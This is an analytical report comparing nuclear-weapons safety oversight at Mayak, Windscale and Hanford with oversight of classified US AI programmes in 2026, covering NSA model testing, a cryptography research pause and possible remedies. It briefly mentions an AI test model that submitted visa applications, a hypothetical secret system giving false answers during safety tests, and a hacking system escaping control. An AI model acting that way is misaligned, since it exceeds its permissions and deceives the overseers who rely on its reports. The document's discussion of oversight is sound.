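The board needs three members to make formal decisions and has had fewer since January 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* reports that acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. A 2019 law stops most members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Summers delegated some powers to the staff before leaving, including the power to require reports from the department.

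The staff cannot fully replace the board. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, reported in October 2025 that after a year with fewer than three members the agency could offer "only nonbinding advice". The department can ignore informal advice much more easily than a formal recommendation. It could always reject a recommendation, but in 1990 it had to answer one publicly and then replace a plan that the board had found inadequate.

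Summers was fairly optimistic when he left. In Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*, he said there were strong signs of support from the administration, which had proposed a larger budget for the agency. But nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a campaigners' appeal from August 2026, said the board still had one member. It also accused the department of restricting the board's access to weapons sites, including Los Alamos, where production of plutonium bomb cores was increasing.

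The board's chair made a similar complaint in a letter to Congress in the summer of 2026, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). The chair wrote that the board could not obtain unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. Without the schedules, inspectors may not know when to be present for the most dangerous jobs. The law that created the board is still in force, so an outside check can lose much of its strength without Congress abolishing it.

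### The three sites and the five functions

The table shows who carried out each oversight function. Hanford has two columns because its oversight changed so much.

| Function | Mayak, 1957 | Windscale, 1957 | Hanford, 1949 | Hanford, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | National norms, which the ministry could override | The Authority, except that ministers controlled waste discharges | The AEC, on specialists' advice, with no legal limit on emissions | The Energy Department, with federal limits on doses from airborne releases |
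| Measuring | The plant, with doctors from the closed health service | The Authority | The contractor, joined by the Air Force for the Green Run | The contractor, with the board pressing for more |
| Inspecting, with power to stop work | Closed health inspectors, not known to have stopped anything | No licensing inspectors | The contractor's safety staff | The board could inspect but not stop work |
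| Investigating accidents | The ministry | The Authority's own committee, then Fleck's committees | No known outside inquiry | The department, the board, Congress and the GAO |
| Informing those at risk | Nothing about the cause until 1989 | Public milk ban, with the full report secret until 1988 | Nothing about the Green Run until 1986 | Published recommendations and public hearings |

All three operators largely oversaw themselves in the early years, so self-oversight was not unique to the Soviet Union. It is the most likely reason nobody outside Mayak questioned the uncooled tank. Yet the AEC, under a similar arrangement, greatly reduced Hanford's emissions because its leaders chose to. Two years later, they wanted a large release for military reasons, and nobody outside the AEC could prevent it.

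Britain and the United States were also secretive, for about as long as the Soviet Union was. Of the people living near the three plants, only those near Windscale learned of the danger at the time, so living in a democracy was not enough to keep people informed. The Soviet system probably made the most difference to what people could do about the harm. Residents near Windscale could claim compensation and question the prime minister through their member of parliament, and Americans could eventually demand documents by law. Mayak's prisoners and conscripts could not even refuse to work in the contaminated area.

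Three sites are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, especially since Mayak had all of them. The events also differed greatly in scale. A milk ban is much easier to announce than the permanent removal of 10,000 people, and a British government facing an accident as large as Mayak's might have been less open.

The ferrocyanide case cannot show that an outside board prevents explosions, because the tanks could no longer explode. Conditions were also unusually favourable for the board, since Hanford's reactors had stopped producing plutonium and its demands cost money but did not delay any bombs. In 1956 Mayak was producing at full speed in an arms race, and a board that could only recommend might have been overruled on tank 14.

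## Safety oversight of classified AI programmes

Governments now build, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) in secret. In the United States, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do most of this work, often with models (trained AI systems) from private companies. These programmes have more outside checks than Mayak had, because legislators, judges and auditors can examine at least some of them. But their reviews mostly cover legality and spending, and the agencies that run the programmes write and apply most of the safety rules.

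The table applies the five oversight functions to classified American AI in December 2026.

| Function | Who mainly holds it | Part played by others |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The White House and the Defense Department | Congress can pass laws and attach conditions to budgets |
| Measuring | The agency that uses the system | Companies test their own models before they supply them |
| Inspecting, with power to stop work | Officials in the agency's own chain of command | Inspectors general can inspect but not stop work; Congress can withhold money |
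| Investigating accidents | The agency and its inspector general | Congressional committees and their auditors |
| Informing those at risk | The agency, under classification rules | Committees hear evidence in closed session |

### Rules that agencies apply to themselves

The Biden White House issued the most detailed public safety rules for classified AI programmes in October 2024, in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to test the system, weigh its risks and keep a yearly inventory, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards.

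In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework and told officials to review actions taken under it. The revocation did not by itself cancel the framework, but it is unclear whether the framework is still in force in December 2026. A president can also replace such a policy with a classified one, and people outside the government might not find out for years. The April 2025 rules for AI in civilian agencies are no substitute for the framework because they exclude national-security systems.

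Weapons have a separate rule, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous hacking tools. The reviewers may be more detached than the engineers building a weapon, but they all answer to the same secretary, as Minsredmash's commissions answered to its minister. Congress has required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so the defence committees should at least learn of a repeal.

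Inspectors general come closer to an outside check. They work inside an agency but have their own staff with security clearances, can demand documents, and report to both the agency head and Congress. The defence secretary can block an audit of intelligence or operational matters on national-security grounds, but must then give Congress the reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but did not reinstate anyone.

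Congress is outside the executive branch. Intelligence agencies must by law keep its intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and its power to refuse funding is the closest it has to a power to stop a secret programme. Its main weakness is a lack of technical knowledge. The committees have few AI specialists, depend heavily on what an agency tells them, and cannot discuss classified evidence with experts who have no clearance. The Soviet Central Committee had a similar problem with Slavsky's memorandum in 1957, but American committees at least include members of the opposition, who have a reason to doubt what officials tell them.

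### Government tests of private models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests privately developed models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's agreements with major developers are voluntary and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI does not run intelligence or weapons programmes, so it is fairly independent of them, but it sees only what developers agree to submit.

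An executive order of June 2026 added secret tests by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to create a classified measure of models' hacking ability and decide which models would count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the tests and may never learn the results. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the order as a shift from public discussion of AI safety towards operational assessment by security agencies.

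On paper, the order gives the NSA no control over model releases. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) also finds no government veto and says developers still decide when to release a model.

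The government may be stricter in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain how the government stopped them. The companies might have agreed to a request, which would fit the order, but a request from an agency that can shape future rules and contracts is hard to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government's reasons were good. They also may not know which companies take part, because the agency's deputy director did not name them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

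These tests do little to check the government's own secret systems. They mainly measure how much a model could help an attacker, and a model that passes can still give a military analyst bad advice. The NSA also has a use for models that are good at hacking, so it may be testing tools it wants for itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

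Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on topics including "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

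Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such a system could help companies avoid accidents by learning from each other's near misses. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael works for the Pentagon. They would be poorly placed to judge a failure in classified AI because they could well be judging their own organisations.

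### Where public law stops

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, but it does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and secret services, however dangerous their systems are. Its main legal basis is that EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act still applies to the civilian uses.

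California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 is already in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. These laws apply to companies, and a state generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, so they would not cover a model that the NSA built for itself.

Companies that supply secret programmes remain subject to state law for their commercial models, and a dangerous flaw in a commercial model may also exist in a classified version of it. But SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets developers remove details from published documents to protect national security. The Illinois law will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor without a security clearance could examine how a company trains and tests its models, but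 probably not what an agency does with one on a classified network.

State laws can therefore improve the models that agencies buy, but they don't give anyone the right to inspect how agencies use those models in classified work.

### The pause in cryptography research

The dispute over AI and cryptography in late 2026 shows how quickly private research can come under government secrecy. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Specialists test it by trying to break it, and AI models have become very good at this.

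In July 2026 a company could still publish such work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The world was also moving to post-quantum cryptography, new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was the perfect time for a powerful, publicly available way to find weaknesses, because people could gain real confidence in the problems on which the new standards rely.

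Other findings stayed private. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

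On 2 December the government warned the public and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines.

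The joint statement does not mention a pause, and accounts differ on whether every company agreed to one. VandeHei calls this unclear. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that all three companies paused their work, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The statement is compatible with a pause, because companies can restrict access to findings and also stop looking for more. But it cites with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that the companies had doubts about a long pause.

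The same sources said the NSA was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. It is unclear whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because a weakness in widely used cryptography endangers American banks and hospitals but can also help the agency read foreign messages. Its public call to replace the affected systems is evidence that it is not hiding weaknesses in order to exploit them. But if the NSA sees every result first, it would decide how long everyone else has to wait, despite its competing interests.

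### What the public learned

The public warning was far better than the unexplained bans imposed on villagers near Mayak, because the government and the companies said that some existing cryptography was weak and recommended a specific replacement.

They did not name the weak algorithms, which makes it harder for an organisation to know what to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) also notes that two official notices of 2 December differ. Three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice, described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true because a serious threat may still be years away, but a hospital or small bank needs to know how many years it has to prepare.

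Secrecy may also keep out people who could help. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work once officials classified it. Secrecy similarly hampered the Soviet specialists on the Techa. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, so a clearance rule could exclude many of the staff best able to judge a result.

The pause's effect on the American lead is hard to estimate. The pause at Anthropic had lasted nearly two months by early December, and one source mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working and the same gap applied to code-breaking, both of which are uncertain, 60 days would use up two-thirds of the lead. But continuing the research would have produced more findings for Chinese spies to steal, a danger that VandeHei says worried intelligence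 officials.

### Does the comparison with Mayak hold?

Classified AI programmes most resemble the Soviet plutonium programme in that the same officials run or use the technology and judge its safety. Minsredmash needed plutonium and also decided whether its waste tanks were safe. An American defence or intelligence agency that wants a new AI system can likewise set many of the limits on it, test it and investigate its failures.

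The case for letting the operator judge is also similar. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. British ministers made much the same argument in 1958 when they exempted the Atomic Energy Authority from licensing. The argument is weaker for AI because companies, universities and CAISI employ many people who could examine a model if the government let them.

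Haste is a weaker similarity between Mayak and the cryptography case. Soviet leaders pushed Mayak to produce plutonium and kept it running through the clean-up, whereas the NSA reportedly asked companies to slow down. But the pause concerned private research, and outsiders cannot see whether the agency's own code-breaking work also slowed. Fear of China gives the agency a reason to continue that work.

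The greatest difference is that private companies develop the leading American models. These companies found the cryptographic weaknesses, reported them and published a joint statement that did not simply repeat the government's position. Mayak's managers had no comparable independence. But companies have their own interests and, by the Associated Press's description, the accord AI executives signed in September would effectively have the industry police itself. A company that depends on secret contracts may also become less willing to criticise its customer.

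Courts and legislatures also provide oversight, but secrecy weakens both. The American government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends a lawsuit before the court examines the facts. Secrecy can also keep people from learning that something harmed them, and they can't sue until they know.

Someone harmed by a failure of classified AI might never find out. The 1957 explosion left strontium in the soil, which let Medvedev and other outsiders work out what had happened from published research. If a secret AI system wrongly marks a person as a threat, or gives its operators false answers during a safety test, the best evidence may be a log that the agency controls and can delete. Satellite images can show a large data centre, and investigators can estimate its electricity use, but neither reveals how the model behaves.

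There are exceptions. A hacking system that escapes control may leave traces on its victims' computers. Other people can rediscover a mathematical weakness without the first discoverer's files, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found theirs separately.

An AI failure may be easier for investigators with access to study than the explosion of tank 14, which they cannot repeat. If an agency has kept the exact model, its settings and its inputs, investigators can run the model thousands of times and look for the same error. Oversight of secret AI therefore depends even more than nuclear oversight on who has access, what records the agency must keep, and for how long.

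### Should advanced AI become a secret state project?

Some writers want the state to take over the most advanced AI work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be safer under an elected president's chain of command, with constitutional checks, than under company executives.

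Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson replied to this kind of proposal in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They thought that centralisation might strengthen or weaken security, since a single project would have more protection but would also attract more serious attacks, and that its effect on the race with China was unclear. Their main objection was that a single project would concentrate power, because rival companies would no longer limit one another and the government would no longer be separate from the developer. Their best guess was that centralising would be a mistake.

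Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected on different grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that an American crash programme would alarm China and might provoke sabotage or worse, and they doubted that the United States could hide the necessary data centres.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, concentrated on safety in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argued that if only a small group inside a secret project can study its AI, only that group can notice that its plan for controlling the AI is wrong. He wanted many more outside researchers to be able to examine the evidence and criticise the plan.

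Mayak supports Kokotajlo's argument better than any of the other arguments, because no outsider is known to have checked the plant's judgement that tank 14 was safe without cooling. But Mayak does not show that several competing projects would be safer than one, because a company racing its competitors might also have left the tank uncooled. It also does not refute Aschenbrenner's point about constitutional checks, because the Soviet Union had few such checks. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on whether those checks would still work inside a project that most judges, legislators and scientists could not see.

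The cryptography dispute has renewed this argument on a smaller scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees code-breaking research, and called encryption "a little bit of special case". The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Altman's reasoning is more convincing for a few months, while people replace weak systems, but Soghoian's becomes stronger the longer the restrictions last because foreign researchers have more time to catch up.

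### Outside boards with security clearances

One remedy is a permanent board, like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts hold clearances but do not work for the agencies they inspect. Members of an AI board would need to see test results and incident reports and to run the models themselves. If they could read only an agency's summary, they would be in the same position as the Central Committee in 1957.

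Each additional person with access could leak secrets, and the proportional increase in risk is larger in a small programme. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year. A programme with 1,000 staff can then expect one leak a year, and 20 inspectors would raise that by only 2 per cent. The same inspectors would double the risk in a team of 20. The small cryptography team that the NSA reportedly wanted would therefore be one of the hardest places to add a board, unless only two or three members visited and left all the material on site.

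A board also needs protection from the government it inspects. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold clearances and review counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members. The law gives members six-year terms and lets them stay on after those terms expire, but it does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them. A rule allowing removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, might protect a board better if the courts upheld it, but it could also delay the removal of a member who was careless with secrets.

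### Reporting a hazard from inside

An employee often knows about a problem before any inspector does. At Mayak, an employee could report a problem only to a superior, while American intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

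The law, which was not written with AI safety in mind, covers serious problems, abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an engineer reports that a model has not had enough testing, a lawyer might call this a policy dispute that the law does not protect. A clear right to report an untested assumption or an ignored test result would help, as would extending that right to company researchers whose work becomes classified only after they have begun it.

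Senior officials can also block the channel. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible and urgent. Letting employees go directly to the committees would prevent this, but more people would then handle secrets, and some complaints would be mistaken. A mistaken complaint about a safety test might delay work by a few weeks, which is minor unless the system is in use in a war.

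### Publishing after a delay

Some information becomes much less dangerous once people have acted on it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Officials could name the affected algorithms once most of the important systems have moved, and publish the full methods later. In the meantime, a cleared panel from outside the NSA could check whether the weaknesses are as serious as the agency believes.

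Publishing the method can still harm security after a delay. A foreign service may have stored encrypted messages for years, and it could read some of them once it learned the method. Publication would also help attackers target organisations that had not yet replaced their systems. But a long delay gives those organisations less reason to hurry and prevents most cryptographers from checking whether related systems have the same flaw.

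The date should therefore be hard to postpone. A rule could require an agency to publish after, say, two years unless a judge or an outside board accepted its reasons for waiting longer. For accidents involving classified AI, a short public account similar to Britain's White Paper on the Windscale fire could come much sooner, with target names and technical details removed.
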